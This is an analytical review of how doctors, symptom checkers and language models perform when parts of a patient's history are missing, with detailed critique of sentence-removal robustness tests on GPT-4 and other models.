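Unlike a radiologist, who has only what is on the form, a doctor seeing a patient can ask for more. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, tested how well doctors do this by sending them actors posing as patients. The doctors didn't know which patients were actors. Each actor followed one of four scripts and hinted at a complication, but explained it only if the doctor followed up.

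Some of the complications were medical and others came from the patient's life. UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care* describes a patient whose diabetes is out of control because they have lost their health insurance and can't afford the medicine. Raising the dose, the textbook response, won't help this patient. Weiner and colleagues found that doctors produced an error-free plan in 73% of visits without complications. That fell to 22% when the patient's circumstances mattered, and to 9% when there was a medical complication as well. Doctors were less likely to follow up on hints about circumstances than on medical ones.

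The drop from 73% to 22% is much larger than any in the radiology table, except for the neck scans. But it measures treatment plans, so it can reflect both doctors who never learned the key fact and doctors who learned it but still chose the wrong plan. The actors also withheld the specific fact the plan depended on, which ordinary patients do only some of the time.

*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, which looks back at 400 such visits, reports that doctors who missed the hints were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit. The extra tests mostly reflected investigation of the wrong problem rather than caution. The paper also cites research with actors in which nearly a third of the examination steps in the medical record had never taken place. A model given such a record will therefore receive reassuring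 results from examinations that were never done.

Later work has tried to fix the problem rather than just measure it, and has used real patients instead of actors. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a programme, begun by the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2013, in which patients recorded their visits and doctors then received feedback on which hints they had followed up. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* describes a trial of software that collects patients' answers to seven questions before the visit, about things such as missed medicines and trouble getting equipment, and shows the answers to the doctor at the top of the note. Both approaches assume that patients won't volunteer these facts and that doctors often won't ask.

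### Do doctors become more cautious when they know less?

Clinicians are supposed to become more cautious when a patient's history is incomplete, but there is less evidence than one might expect that they do.

In a study by Hampton and colleagues, physicians scored their confidence after each step. They ordered an average of 5.5 tests per patient, both for the 41 patients whose diagnosis they were sure of and for the 23 they were unsure about. Tests on the second group came back abnormal more often (31% against 21%), so there was some reason to test those patients more. Physicians' individual habits seem to have affected the number of tests more than doubt did, since the average ranged from 4.6 tests per patient for one physician to 10 for another.

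Doctors become more confident as they learn more about the same patient, but it is less clear that they recognize when a case is too hard for them. In the 1992 study, internists' confidence in what turned out to be the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the laboratory tests. In the study of foot X-rays, a drawing of where it hurt raised confidence from 8.1 to 8.4, while accuracy rose from 79% to 82%.

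The People's Pharmacy's *Even Doctors Who Flunked Tests Were Confident About Their Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a 2013 experiment in which Meyer and colleagues gave over 100 internists four vignettes, two easy and two hard. Each case unfolded in four stages. At each stage, the doctors gave possible diagnoses, said what further resources they wanted and rated their confidence. About half of them diagnosed the easy cases correctly and only 6% the hard ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 on the easy cases to 6.4 on the hard ones. If we read 6.4 out of 10 as a 64% chance of being right, they were overconfident on the hard cases by more than 50 percentage points.

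Doctors who were more confident asked for fewer tests, so misplaced confidence could well have kept them from finding their mistakes. On the hard cases, the doctors asked for more reference material, such as textbooks. But they mostly didn't ask for more tests or a colleague's opinion, according to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, which includes an interview with one of the researchers.

Meyer's experiment makes it doubtful that doctors can sense when they are likely to be wrong, but it didn't directly test what they do when a symptom is missing. The doctors eventually saw all the information the researchers had prepared, but couldn't interpret it in the hard cases. They were also answering questions online, with no real patient at risk.

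In one survey, researchers asked six groups of physicians how likely a disease was after a positive test. They gave most of the groups different figures for how common the disease was, and gave one group no figure. Nobody can calculate the probability without that figure, because a positive result for a very rare disease is often a false alarm. Yet in every group, including the one without a figure, 67% to 82% of physicians chose the same answer, a probability of 95% to 99.9%, which was correct only when a quarter of patients had the disease. The researchers estimated that about 9% of the physicians knew how to do the calculation.

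This amounts to a removal test, and the doctors' answers were stable when they should have changed. The task is artificial, and a doctor who can't do the calculation may still be wary of a surprising result in practice. But other research supports the general finding. Across 77 articles in which clinicians rated their confidence in a diagnosis, the ratings did not match their accuracy well at any level of experience.

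A language model that stays confident when an important symptom is left out is therefore making a mistake that many doctors also make. It would be unfair to compare it with an ideal doctor who always notices the gap. But an overconfident doctor often has safeguards that a chatbot user doesn't, such as a nurse who disagrees, a test result that doesn't fit the diagnosis, or a patient who returns a week later no better.

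### Symptom checkers on paper and in waiting rooms

Researchers have tested symptom checkers this way more often than chatbots, and for longer. In the best-known study, from 2015, Semigran and colleagues entered 45 vignettes into 23 symptom checkers. The programs listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of 770 evaluations, according to Schmieding and colleagues. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a 2019 review by Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, includes a follow-up in which physicians diagnosed the same vignettes and put the correct diagnosis first 72.1% of the time.

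Symptom checkers often ask questions that a short vignette doesn't answer. Before Schmieding and colleagues reused the 45 cases in 2020, two physicians added details that the apps were likely to ask about, such as when the main symptom began and how bad the pain was. The researchers also wrote rules for what to enter when an app asked about something the vignette still left out. These steps make the comparison between apps fairer, but they also make the apps look better by removing the problem of the incomplete history.

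Asking more questions seems to improve diagnosis. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, ran 50 vignettes through 12 tools. The most accurate tool asked an average of 46 questions and listed the correct diagnosis first in 72% of cases. The least accurate asked fewer than ten, didn't ask for the user's age or sex, and listed the correct diagnosis first in 22%. The number of questions accounted for about 71% of the variation in first-choice accuracy between tools. This is only suggestive, because the study tested few tools and a company that writes more questions may also have built a better program in other ways.

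However, the number of questions had little to do with whether the tools got the urgency right. For emergencies and other urgent cases, about 29% of the advice was less urgent than it should have been, compared with 13% for non-urgent cases.

The apps showed little sign of improving before chatbots arrived. Chambers and colleagues, whose review covers studies up to 2018, found that automated triage tended to be more cautious than health professionals. In the 2015 test, the apps recognised 79% of emergencies. When Schmieding and colleagues repeated it with the apps available in 2020, the newer apps sent fewer people to hospital unnecessarily but recognised fewer than 60% of emergencies. None of them beat ordinary people at both recognising an emergency and recognising when self-care was enough.

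Real patients leave gaps in what they report. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) asked patients in an American emergency department to use the Ada app while they waited for a doctor. Three emergency physicians later read what the patients had entered, without seeing the patients or their records, and gave their own diagnoses. The table compares the results with those of other studies, two of which come from a review by Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*.

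| Cases | Who supplied the answers | Correct diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 45 vignettes, 23 apps (Semigran's study) | Researchers | 34% |
| 50 vignettes, 12 apps (Ceney and colleagues) | A researcher with no clinical training | 37.7% |
| 214 low-priority emergency patients, one app (Wallace and colleagues) | Patients, in an interview that used the app's questions | 37.9% |
| 34 patients with inflammatory arthritis, WebMD (Wallace and colleagues) | Patients, on their own | 19% |
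| 30 emergency patients, Ada (Fraser and colleagues) | Patients, on their own | 30% |
| The same 30 patients, three physicians reading their answers (Fraser and colleagues) | Patients, on their own | 47% |

The two lowest figures come from patients who entered their own symptoms, as one would expect if people leave things out. But the illnesses differ too much between studies for the table to prove that omissions lowered accuracy. Wallace and colleagues found that the accuracy of a single symptom checker, WebMD, ranged from 3% to 53% depending on the conditions studied. Emergency department patients are also hard for anyone to diagnose. In Fraser's study, a third of those with complete data went home with only a symptom, such as chest pain, as their final diagnosis.

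The last two rows of the table are the most useful because Ada and the physicians had exactly the same information. The physicians did better on the first diagnosis, though with 30 patients the difference could be due to chance. When each could list three diagnoses, the gap nearly closed, at 63% for Ada and 69% for the physicians. Both seemed usually able to list the right condition from what patients typed, but to have more difficulty choosing it, as in the primary care visits of 1988.

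At least two of the three physicians judged Ada's triage advice unsafe for 5 of 37 patients (14%), and all three did for 2 (5%). They based these judgements on the symptoms the patients had entered. If a patient with chest pain forgot to mention that it spread to his arm, the physicians wouldn't have known either, and could have approved advice that was dangerous for him. The actual rate of unsafe advice could therefore be higher than 14%.

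*Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of six apps in which doctors entered 400 vignettes. Apps often ask about things that even a detailed vignette doesn't cover, and the researchers thought laypeople would be unable to answer properly. Using doctors is a sensible way to test the software, but the scores only show how the apps perform when a doctor uses them. It would help to know how the same app performs when a layperson enters the same case. The best app in the study put the correct diagnosis first more often than three experienced physicians did. The researchers work for Avey, the company that makes that app, and their colleagues wrote the vignettes, so I would put more weight on their reason for avoiding lay users than on the ranking.

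### What a risk calculator does with an empty box

Clinical prediction models are formulas that calculate a patient's risk from a fixed list of findings, so their designers have to decide how to handle any finding the user leaves blank.

The simplest models make no allowance for missing answers. The Wells score, which doctors use when they suspect a clot in the leg, gives one point each for findings such as a visibly swollen calf and a previous clot. A patient with two or more points normally goes straight for an ultrasound scan, while one with fewer has a blood test first. If the woman with the sore calf gets one point for swelling and nobody asks whether she has had a clot before, her score stays at one, just as if she had said no.

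More elaborate calculators can withhold a result until the user fills in the box, or they can estimate the missing value. To see how much the method matters, suppose, using invented figures, that a woman with her other findings has a 15% risk of a clot if she has never had one and a 50% risk if she has, and that one in ten such women has had one.

| What the calculator does with the blank | Estimated risk of a clot |
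|---|---|
| Treats it as "no" | 15% |
| Inserts the average answer, as if she had had a tenth of a clot | 17.3% |
| Works out the risk for each answer and averages them (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 15%) | 18.5% |
| Uses her other answers to judge how likely a previous clot is | 36% |

The second row assumes a logistic model, the usual kind, which adds up the findings on the log-odds scale. Inserting an average on that scale doesn't give the average risk, so the second and third rows differ. The last row supposes that she mentions wearing a compression stocking, which partly makes up for nobody having asked about earlier clots. If 60% of women like her who wear one have had a clot, her risk is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15%, or 36%.

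Designers can also build a second model without the question and switch to it when the answer is missing. If answers are missing by chance, this model also gives 18.5%. But if nurses at the clinic that supplied the data skipped the question mainly for patients who looked well, a model fitted to those patients would give a lower figure. That figure could be right for the clinic but wrong for a woman at home who left the answer blank because she didn't understand the question.

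Researchers building a clinical model can use the outcome to fill gaps in old records, since a patient who turned out to have a clot is more likely to have had one before. When a new patient uses the model, nobody knows the outcome yet, so the method for filling gaps has to work without it.

Some symptom checkers handle missing answers in a more principled way. Ada and Avey both use a Bayesian network, which represents how diseases and symptoms make one another more or less likely. Such a network can average over every possible answer to a question the user hasn't been asked. Hammoud and colleagues explain that Avey also estimates which unasked question would change its current diagnosis the most, and asks that one next. For the woman with the sore calf, this is better than using any of the figures in the table, because one short question would change her risk from 18.5% to either 15% or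 50%.

All these methods depend on knowing that something is missing. On a form, an empty box for previous clots makes the gap obvious. A chatbot receives ordinary prose with no list of what it should contain, so it has to detect that the user hasn't said whether they have had a clot before, and that this matters.

### What to expect from a chatbot

If chatbots behave like the doctors and programs in these studies, their answers to short messages should often look sensible, because the main complaint is usually enough to suggest the right condition. Deleting one detail should lower average accuracy modestly, perhaps by about ten percentage points, with most of the drop coming from the few cases that depend on that detail. The chatbots' confidence probably won't fall as much as their accuracy. Asking more questions should improve the diagnosis more reliably than it improves the advice on urgency.

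These expectations are tentative. The ten-point figure comes mainly from radiologists who lacked the history but still had the image. A chatbot that has only the history, and loses part of it, could do much worse. But a language model has read far more medicine than any symptom checker contains and can pick up hints in free text that a form would miss, so the record of the older apps may be too pessimistic a guide. The point about confidence is based on doctors facing hard cases and difficult calculations, and a model could be better or worse than they are at noticing missing information. Experiments that give ChatGPT the history alone, or compare language models with physicians at emergency triage, are more direct evidence than anything from the clinic.

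## The sentence-removal experiment on ChatGPT

In *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis* (March 2025), Zada, Tam and colleagues, a Canadian team, reported an early sentence-removal test on a chatbot. They took medical exam questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether the new answers were still correct. They called the method EvalPrompt. Most of the answers stayed correct, so the researchers described the model as robust, but they also concluded that it was unsuitable for self-diagnosis.

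The experiment used GPT-4, which is now obsolete. The project goes back to a July 2023 preprint by Barnard, Van Sittert and Rambhatla, *Self-Diagnosis and Large Language Models*, which warned that such models were overconfident when their recommendations were wrong. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4's June 2023 version for October 23, 2026. OpenAI had already removed several of its successors, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. We therefore can't learn much from EvalPrompt about how well today's chatbots diagnose. But reviewers still cite its results, and any removal test has to deal with the same design problems.

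### How the test worked

The researchers used sample questions for Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams for future doctors. They judged Steps 2 and 3 too complex for the general public and left out questions that relied on images, leaving 94 questions. To make these more like something a person might type, they deleted the answer options and changed "which of the following" to "what." They sent each question to GPT-4 separately and set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero.

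Three experts and three people without medical expertise independently labelled each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or ambiguous by comparing it with the official one. A University of Waterloo press release, *AI's medical diagnostic skills still need a check-up*, refers to medical students assessing the answers, so the experts were probably not practising doctors.

In one question described in the press release, a man has a rash on his wrists and hands. He works on a farm at weekends, studies mortuary science, raises homing pigeons and uses a new laundry detergent. The model gave the detergent as the cause, but the correct answer was the latex gloves he wore as a mortuary student.

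All six raters marked 29 of the 94 answers correct, and only those 29 questions went on to the second stage. The researchers deleted each sentence of a question in turn, except the last one, which contained the question itself. This produced 152 variants, each missing one sentence. GPT-4 answered them all, and the same six raters marked the answers, again using the original answer key.

### How many answers were correct

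The share of correct answers depends heavily on how many raters had to agree:

| Who marked the answer correct | Full questions (94) | Variants with one sentence removed (152) |
|---|---|---|
| All six raters | 29 (31%) | 92 (61%) |
| All three experts | 35 (37%) | 96 (63%) |
| All three non-experts | 33 (35%) | 111 (73%) |
| Each rater separately | 39 to 51 (41% to 54%) | 105 to 133 (69% to 88%) |

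(Another table in the paper implies 114 rather than 111 for the non-experts on the variants. The difference doesn't affect any of the conclusions.)

The average rater marked 80% of the variants correct, but all six raters accepted only 61%, because a single rejection is enough to prevent a unanimous rating. One rater accepted only 105 variants and rejected 47. Those 47 must be among the 60 variants without unanimous acceptance, so at most 13 were rejected only by the other five raters. This strict rater must have been an expert, since all three non-experts accepted at least 111.

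The press release reported that ChatGPT was wrong nearly two thirds of the time. That figure also counts an answer as wrong unless all three experts marked it correct, so an answer that two experts accepted and the third found partially correct is counted as wrong. The experts agreed that an answer was incorrect for only 7 of the 94 questions, and the non-experts did so for 18.

The researchers also used agreement between raters to measure whether the answers were clear. All six raters gave the same label to 32 of the 94 answers (34%). One answer received all four labels, from correct to incorrect. A vague answer or vague marking could cause this disagreement, and the experiment can't separate the two. Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people evaluate language models for health care and found that methods across the field were not standardised enough.

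Deleting the answer options made some questions harder to mark fairly. One of the 94 questions describes white blood cell counts that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7,500 and a standard deviation of 1,000, and asks what counts about half of the people will have. The official answer is below 7,500, but without the options, "above 7,500" and "between about 6,830 and 8,170" are equally correct. GPT-4 happened to give the official answer, but on other questions it may have lost marks for good answers that differed from the key.

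The 31% comes from the stage in which GPT-4 had everything except the answer options. The 61% comes from the stage with incomplete questions, and covers only questions that GPT-4 had already answered correctly. Some later accounts mix up the two stages. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, presents the 31% as a result from prompts with incomplete information.

### Is 61% robust?

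*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a review of robustness tests on medical language models, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance when the input or the context changes. Applying this definition here means comparing ChatGPT's performance before and after the deletion. The researchers chose the 29 questions in the second stage because ChatGPT's original answers to them were all unanimously rated correct. After one sentence was removed, the share of unanimously correct answers fell from 100% to 61% of the variants.

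Zada and colleagues instead average the share of variants that all three experts marked correct and the share that all three non-experts did. They call the result, 68%, far greater than the 31% from the first stage. But the 31% is a stricter figure, since it required six raters to agree rather than three. It also covers all 94 questions, while the 68% covers only those that GPT-4 had already got right. The 68% could therefore be high even if removing sentences made some answers worse.

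This selection also makes the result less useful to someone typing symptoms into a chatbot, who doesn't know whether it would have answered correctly with the full history. Across all 94 questions, 31% received a unanimously correct answer, and about 61% of the variants of those questions kept that answer. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 would answer correctly both with the full question and with a sentence missing, about 19%.

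The true success rate on incomplete questions could be higher than 19%, because GPT-4 might have answered some of the other 65 questions correctly after a deletion. For the man with the rash, deleting the mention of detergent might have led the model to consider his gloves. An imperfect reader can do better with less information, but EvalPrompt could not detect this because it started with only correct answers, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

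The researchers called the model robust because 61% is above their threshold of 60%, which comes from the licensing exam. According to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass, though the exact figure varies. This threshold has no obvious connection to how often a chatbot should give the same answer when a patient forgets something, though it may be a sensible standard for a medical student taking a whole exam. The model passed with 92 of 152 variants and would have failed with 91 (59.9%), so one rater changing one label could have turned "robust" into "not robust."

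The sample is too small to support such a fine distinction. If we treat the variants as independent, a simple 95% confidence interval is:

0.605 ± 1.96 × √(0.605 × 0.395 / 152)

This gives a range of about 53% to 68%. But the variants are not independent. Five variants of the same question share most of their text, so if GPT-4 performs well on a topic, it will probably answer all five correctly. A standard correction multiplies the width of the range by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the average number of variants per question, which is 5.2, and ρ is how similar the results within a question are, usually between 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, which is only a guess, the range widens to about 49% to 72%. Calculating ρ would require the raters' labels for each question, which the researchers offer on request but have not published.

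The team had earlier interpreted the deletions quite differently. *Large Language Models for Self-Diagnosis* (Zada, Tam and colleagues, 2024), the abstract they submitted to the journal in September 2024, reports that non-experts tended to rate more answers as correct in this part of the experiment, and describes this as "an increased risk of spreading medical misinformation." The published figures give some support to that worry, since the number of answers that all the non-experts accepted but at least one expert didn't rose from 4 in the first stage to 22 in the second. Laypeople who are satisfied with answers an expert would question may be less likely to seek a second opinion. However, the strict expert could account for most of those 22 answers, so I wouldn't put much weight on the increase.

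### When the deleted sentence changes the right answer

The answer key causes a more basic problem than the threshold. Consider this invented question:

> A 34-year-old man has had a dull headache and nausea for four days. He works as an accountant. He has no fever. Five days ago, he started using an old gas heater in his bedroom. What is the most likely cause of his symptoms?

The answer is carbon monoxide poisoning. Faulty heaters can produce this gas, which has no smell and can kill. Deleting the sentence about his job doesn't change the answer, since accountants are no more likely than other people to have a faulty heater, so a model's answer shouldn't change either.

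If we delete the sentence about the heater, a migraine or a viral infection becomes more likely than carbon monoxide poisoning, because many people have a headache and nausea for a few days and few of them have been poisoned. But carbon monoxide is still possible and dangerous, so the best response names the common causes and asks whether he uses a gas heater, whether anyone else at home feels ill, and whether he feels better when he goes out.

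EvalPrompt's raters would still have compared the response with the original key:

| Response when the heater is missing | How good it is, given what remains | Likely mark under the original key |
|---|---|---|
| States that the cause is carbon monoxide poisoning | Overconfident, since nothing specific points to it | Correct |
| Suggests a migraine or a viral infection | Reasonable as a diagnosis, but unsafe if it stops there | Incorrect |
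| Lists common causes and asks about heaters and other people at home | Best | Ambiguous or partially correct at most |

The first response gets full marks even though the model has no good basis for it. The model might have guessed luckily, or it might have memorised the question, since anyone can find the sample questions online. The third response, which asks for the missing detail, could save the man's life but gets no marks.

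Zada and colleagues did not sort the deleted sentences by importance, so we don't know how many resembled the accountant's job and how many resembled the heater. This makes the 61% very hard to interpret. Suppose deleting 92 of the 152 sentences made no difference to the right answer and deleting the other 60 changed it. A perfect reader would then match the original key 92 times and score 61%, as GPT-4 did. A model that ignored every deletion and repeated its first answer would score 100% and look more robust than the perfect reader.

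Suppose instead that all 152 sentences were irrelevant or redundant. The perfect reader would score 100%, and GPT-4's 61% would mean trivial changes easily led it to wrong answers. The truth is probably in between. Exam writers include details for a reason, but they often provide several clues to the same diagnosis. If the man's wife also had a headache that went away whenever she left the house, carbon monoxide would remain a strong possibility even if the question didn't mention the heater.

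In a fairer test, an expert would read each shortened question and decide on the best answer before seeing the model's response. If the remaining text doesn't give enough information to settle the case, a response that asks for the missing detail should count as correct, but one that asks needless questions should lose marks.

### How much of the loss came from the raters

Some of the fall from 100% to 61% might have happened without any deletions. The researchers didn't resend the 29 original questions to GPT-4 or ask the raters to mark the original answers again. A tired rater might call an answer partially correct in the second stage after accepting the same answer in the first. GPT-4 could also respond differently to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero.

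When all six raters must agree, small inconsistencies in their ratings can greatly reduce the share of answers counted as correct. Suppose the deletions had no effect on the quality of the answers, and each rater marked an answer correct 92% of the time. If the raters' lapses were unrelated, all six would mark it correct in 0.92⁶, or 61%, of cases. That would reproduce the main result even though the answers were no worse.

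Selecting the questions by unanimity makes this worse. Some of the 29 answers were probably borderline and received six favourable labels partly by luck. When the same people mark similar answers again, they tend to give fewer favourable labels. This effect, called regression to the mean, can look like damage from the deletions.

But inconsistent marking probably explains only part of the result. If each rater had lapsed only 8% of the time, the average rater would have accepted 92% of the variants, but the actual figure was 80%. For at least 12 variants, everyone in one of the two groups marked the answer incorrect, which is unlikely to have happened by accident. Some answers clearly got worse, or at least moved away from the key.

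Of the 60 variants that lost their unanimous rating, only three received the same unfavourable label from all six raters. The raters were split on the other 57. Across all 60, they labelled the answer correct about half the time (178 of 360 labels). Many of these answers may have been slightly less complete than the originals rather than wrong.

The researchers could have controlled for inconsistency in GPT-4 and the raters by putting the 29 original questions through GPT-4 again and mixing the new answers in with the others, without telling the raters which were which. If 80% of the 29 had kept their unanimous rating, the deletions would account for about 19 points of the 39-point loss, and inconsistency for the other 20. Chang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable a model's responses are when they repeat the same prompt, which would show GPT-4's share of the inconsistency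 but not the raters'.

### How closely the test resembles self-diagnosis

Zada and colleagues acknowledge that their questions contain far more detail than most people would type, and use technical knowledge that most people lack. The questions in the second stage averaged about six sentences, so GPT-4 still had about five after a deletion. A person who types 18 words, the average in the chatbot logs described earlier, may leave out most of the history. We can't estimate the effect of leaving out that much by adding up the effects of single deletions. If two sentences contain the same clue, deleting both can make the diagnosis impossible even though deleting either one alone does no harm.

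The procedure also removed information that patients are unlikely to forget. One variant of each question lacked the opening sentence, making up 29 of the 152 variants (19%). In exam cases, that sentence often gives the patient's age and main complaint. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may forget to mention the heater but will almost certainly mention the headache. Other sentences give examination findings or laboratory results, which many people at home don't have. Deleting a sentence from a question like the one about the bell curve doesn't simulate self-diagnosis at all.

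Chang and colleagues found 33 studies that tested the robustness of medical language models, only two of which removed parts of the prompt. They classified EvalPrompt as unlike any real clinical process. In their view, a realistic prompt would usually mark a missing detail as unknown or not documented. That makes sense for a doctor using hospital records, but I think it is the wrong standard for self-diagnosis. The man with the headache would leave out his use of gas heaters rather than write that it was not documented, and deleting the sentence imitates this fairly well. The rest of the prompt is less realistic because it is still a polished exam question.

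The researchers also caution that language models tend to do better on topics that are common in their training data, so they may do worse on rare problems and on questions about underrepresented groups, which this experiment did not examine. They add that answering exam questions is not the same as understanding medicine. However, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, the older model they also tested, and they expected further improvement.

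Zada and colleagues call for a larger collection of self-diagnosis questions that cover more areas of medicine and give less detail, to make future tests more realistic. Shorter questions would be closer to what people type, but many would have no single correct diagnosis. Whoever writes the answer key would have to decide whether the right response to each question is a diagnosis, a follow-up question, or advice to see a doctor that day.

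## How much accuracy language models lose when parts of a case are removed

EvalPrompt deleted sentences regardless of their content, so it treated an incidental detail, such as a patient's job as an accountant, the same as a possible clue to the diagnosis, such as a gas heater. Other researchers have chosen what to change, either hiding a whole category of information, such as every laboratory result, or removing or reversing a single symptom. Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old, so the pattern of the accuracy losses is more useful than their exact size.

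### Hiding one category at a time

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download from Meta, on 469 diagnostic cases. They took 170 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, 170 from MedQA, a large collection of US licensing exam questions, and 129 from MediQ, a benchmark for models that ask questions. Another language model sorted the facts of each case into six categories. The researchers then hid one category at a time, asked Llama for a diagnosis without offering answer options, and compared its accuracy with how it did on the complete cases.

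| Hidden category | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 19.8 |
| Imaging results | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Physical examination | 7.1 |

Hiding past illnesses or social history lowered accuracy less than hiding any of these. One would expect this order in exam cases, because their writers often put the deciding clue in a blood test or a scan.

The four losses add up to 50.7 percentage points, which is more than the model's accuracy on the complete cases, because the losses overlap. If the model needs both a blood test and a scan to diagnose a case, removing either one makes it fail, so the same case counts towards both losses. Not every case contained every category, and only 82 of the 170 journal cases included laboratory results. The model diagnosed fewer than half of the complete cases correctly.

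### What a seven-point loss means at home

The experiment behind this table measured how much symptoms add when the model already has the test results. A person at home usually has no test results, so the table doesn't show that symptoms matter much less than test results for self-diagnosis.

Some of the 100 people with sore calves in the earlier example had been on a long flight. Suppose that every history also includes an ultrasound scan that always shows whether there is a clot.

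| What the reader has | Accuracy with the flights | Accuracy without the flights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and ultrasound | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| History only | 82% | 60% | 22 points |

Deleting the flights from the case lowers accuracy by 22 points when the scan is absent, but doesn't lower it when the scan is included, because the scan already provides the information that the flights helped the model infer. A symptom can also matter more when a test result is included, if it is useful mainly for interpreting that test, but test results more often make symptoms redundant.

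In a second experiment, which comes closer to the situation at home, Wong and colleagues hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main symptom. One case then describes only a 50-year-old man who has had severe lower chest pain for the past hour. The correct diagnosis is acute pancreatitis, which nobody could reliably identify from that description.

| Source of the cases | Accuracy on the complete case | Accuracy with demographics and main symptom only |
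|---|---|---|
| Image Challenge (170 cases) | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| MediQ (129 cases) | 50.4% | 26.0% |
| MedQA (170 cases) | 49.9% | 15.2% |

On these stripped cases, the model lost 24 to 35 points of accuracy, or about two thirds of its correct answers. The cases are about as short as the average message in the chatbot logs, so this loss is probably a better guide to self-diagnosis than the seven-point loss.

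These tests don't measure how often a chatbot gives ordinary people the right diagnosis. Exam questions and journal cases are skewed toward unusual illnesses, while most people with a sore throat have something common. The journal's cases also center on a picture that the model never saw, which partly explains the model's poor score even on the complete versions.

Wong and colleagues call errors on this scale clinically unacceptable, and built a program that chooses follow-up questions to reduce them. But even a perfect diagnostician would lose a lot of accuracy with this information missing. The researchers didn't give the stripped cases to physicians, so we can't tell how much of the models' loss was avoidable.

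### The ranking depends on the questions

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, ran a similar experiment on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,046 MedQA questions about diagnosis, treatment and prevention, and a set of harder questions from Medbullets, a study website for medical students. GPT-4o rewrote each question to leave out one of six categories of information.

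On MedQA, leaving out examination findings or test results reduced accuracy the most, as in the MedClarify experiment. On Medbullets, the most important category was the history of the current illness, such as the main complaint and when it began. Demographic details came next, ahead of examination findings and test results. The researchers' advice to users ranks examinations and tests first, but that ranking comes from MedQA, which has easier questions. The Medbullets result is more relevant to someone who can provide only a history.

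Removing demographic details had little effect on average accuracy on MedQA. In this study, those details included the patient's occupation, which could still matter in a few cases like that of the mortuary student, whose work explained his rash.

These questions were multiple choice, which probably made the losses smaller, because the models had a list of possible answers that people at home don't supply. If the man with the headache forgets to mention his gas heater but "carbon monoxide poisoning" is one of four options, the list gives the model a cause it might not have considered.

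The commercial models lost more accuracy than the small open ones when the researchers left out examination findings or test results, but they don't necessarily cope worse with missing information. Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time on average, so a model that starts at 90% can fall 65 points before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 45% can fall only 20.

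Some models answered certain Medbullets questions more accurately when given less information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on treatment questions without miscellaneous details, such as who came with the patient, and Gemini improved without demographic details. The deleted details may have been distractions, though some of these gains may be due to chance.

Lim and colleagues also tested the effect of false information by telling the models that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. Every model was susceptible, GPT-4o most of all, and a confident claim did more harm than a hedged one. If the woman with the sore calf writes that her doctor has ruled out a clot, when the doctor only said it was unlikely, she may get a less accurate answer than if she hadn't mentioned the visit.

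A few of the small open models scored higher after the false claim. They sometimes reached the correct answer through incoherent explanations, and Lim and colleagues attributed the gains to confusion rather than better medical reasoning.

### When the deletion changes the right answer

In *LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis*, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed one piece of information at a time from 4,603 diagnostic questions in MedQA. Four physicians and other experts helped review the altered questions and correct the answers, which avoided EvalPrompt's problem of marking altered questions against the original answers. The researchers added "none of the above" where none of the options was still right, and an option saying the case made no sense where that was true.

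Their review provides an estimate of how often a single deletion matters:

| What the researchers removed | Altered questions | Questions whose right answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| One symptom | 3,463 | 1,068 (31%) |
| One examination or test result | 3,439 | 411 (12%) |
| The patient's age | 4,008 | 22 (0.5%) |
| The patient's sex | 3,965 | 4 (0.1%) |

Most deletions did not change the correct answer, but almost a third of the symptom deletions did. If EvalPrompt's deletions changed the answer about as often, someone who answered every variant correctly would have matched the original answer key on roughly 70% to 90% of them. GPT-4 matched it on 61%, though inconsistent marking may account for part of the gap.

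Yan and colleagues tested five models. GPT-4 did best, answering 79% of the unaltered questions correctly. Its accuracy barely changed when the deleted detail didn't affect the right answer, falling by 0.7 points without an unimportant symptom and rising by 0.4 points without an unimportant result. Some weaker models lost more accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost 5.9 points without an unimportant result, and a small Llama model lost 4.9 points without an unimportant symptom.

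When a deletion changed the right answer, GPT-4 almost always got the new question wrong. It answered 39 of 1,068 questions correctly after the loss of an important symptom (3.7%) and 22 of 411 after the loss of an important result (5.4%). A model that ignored every deletion would produce a similar pattern, because it would almost never change its answer after an unimportant deletion and would never be right after an important one.

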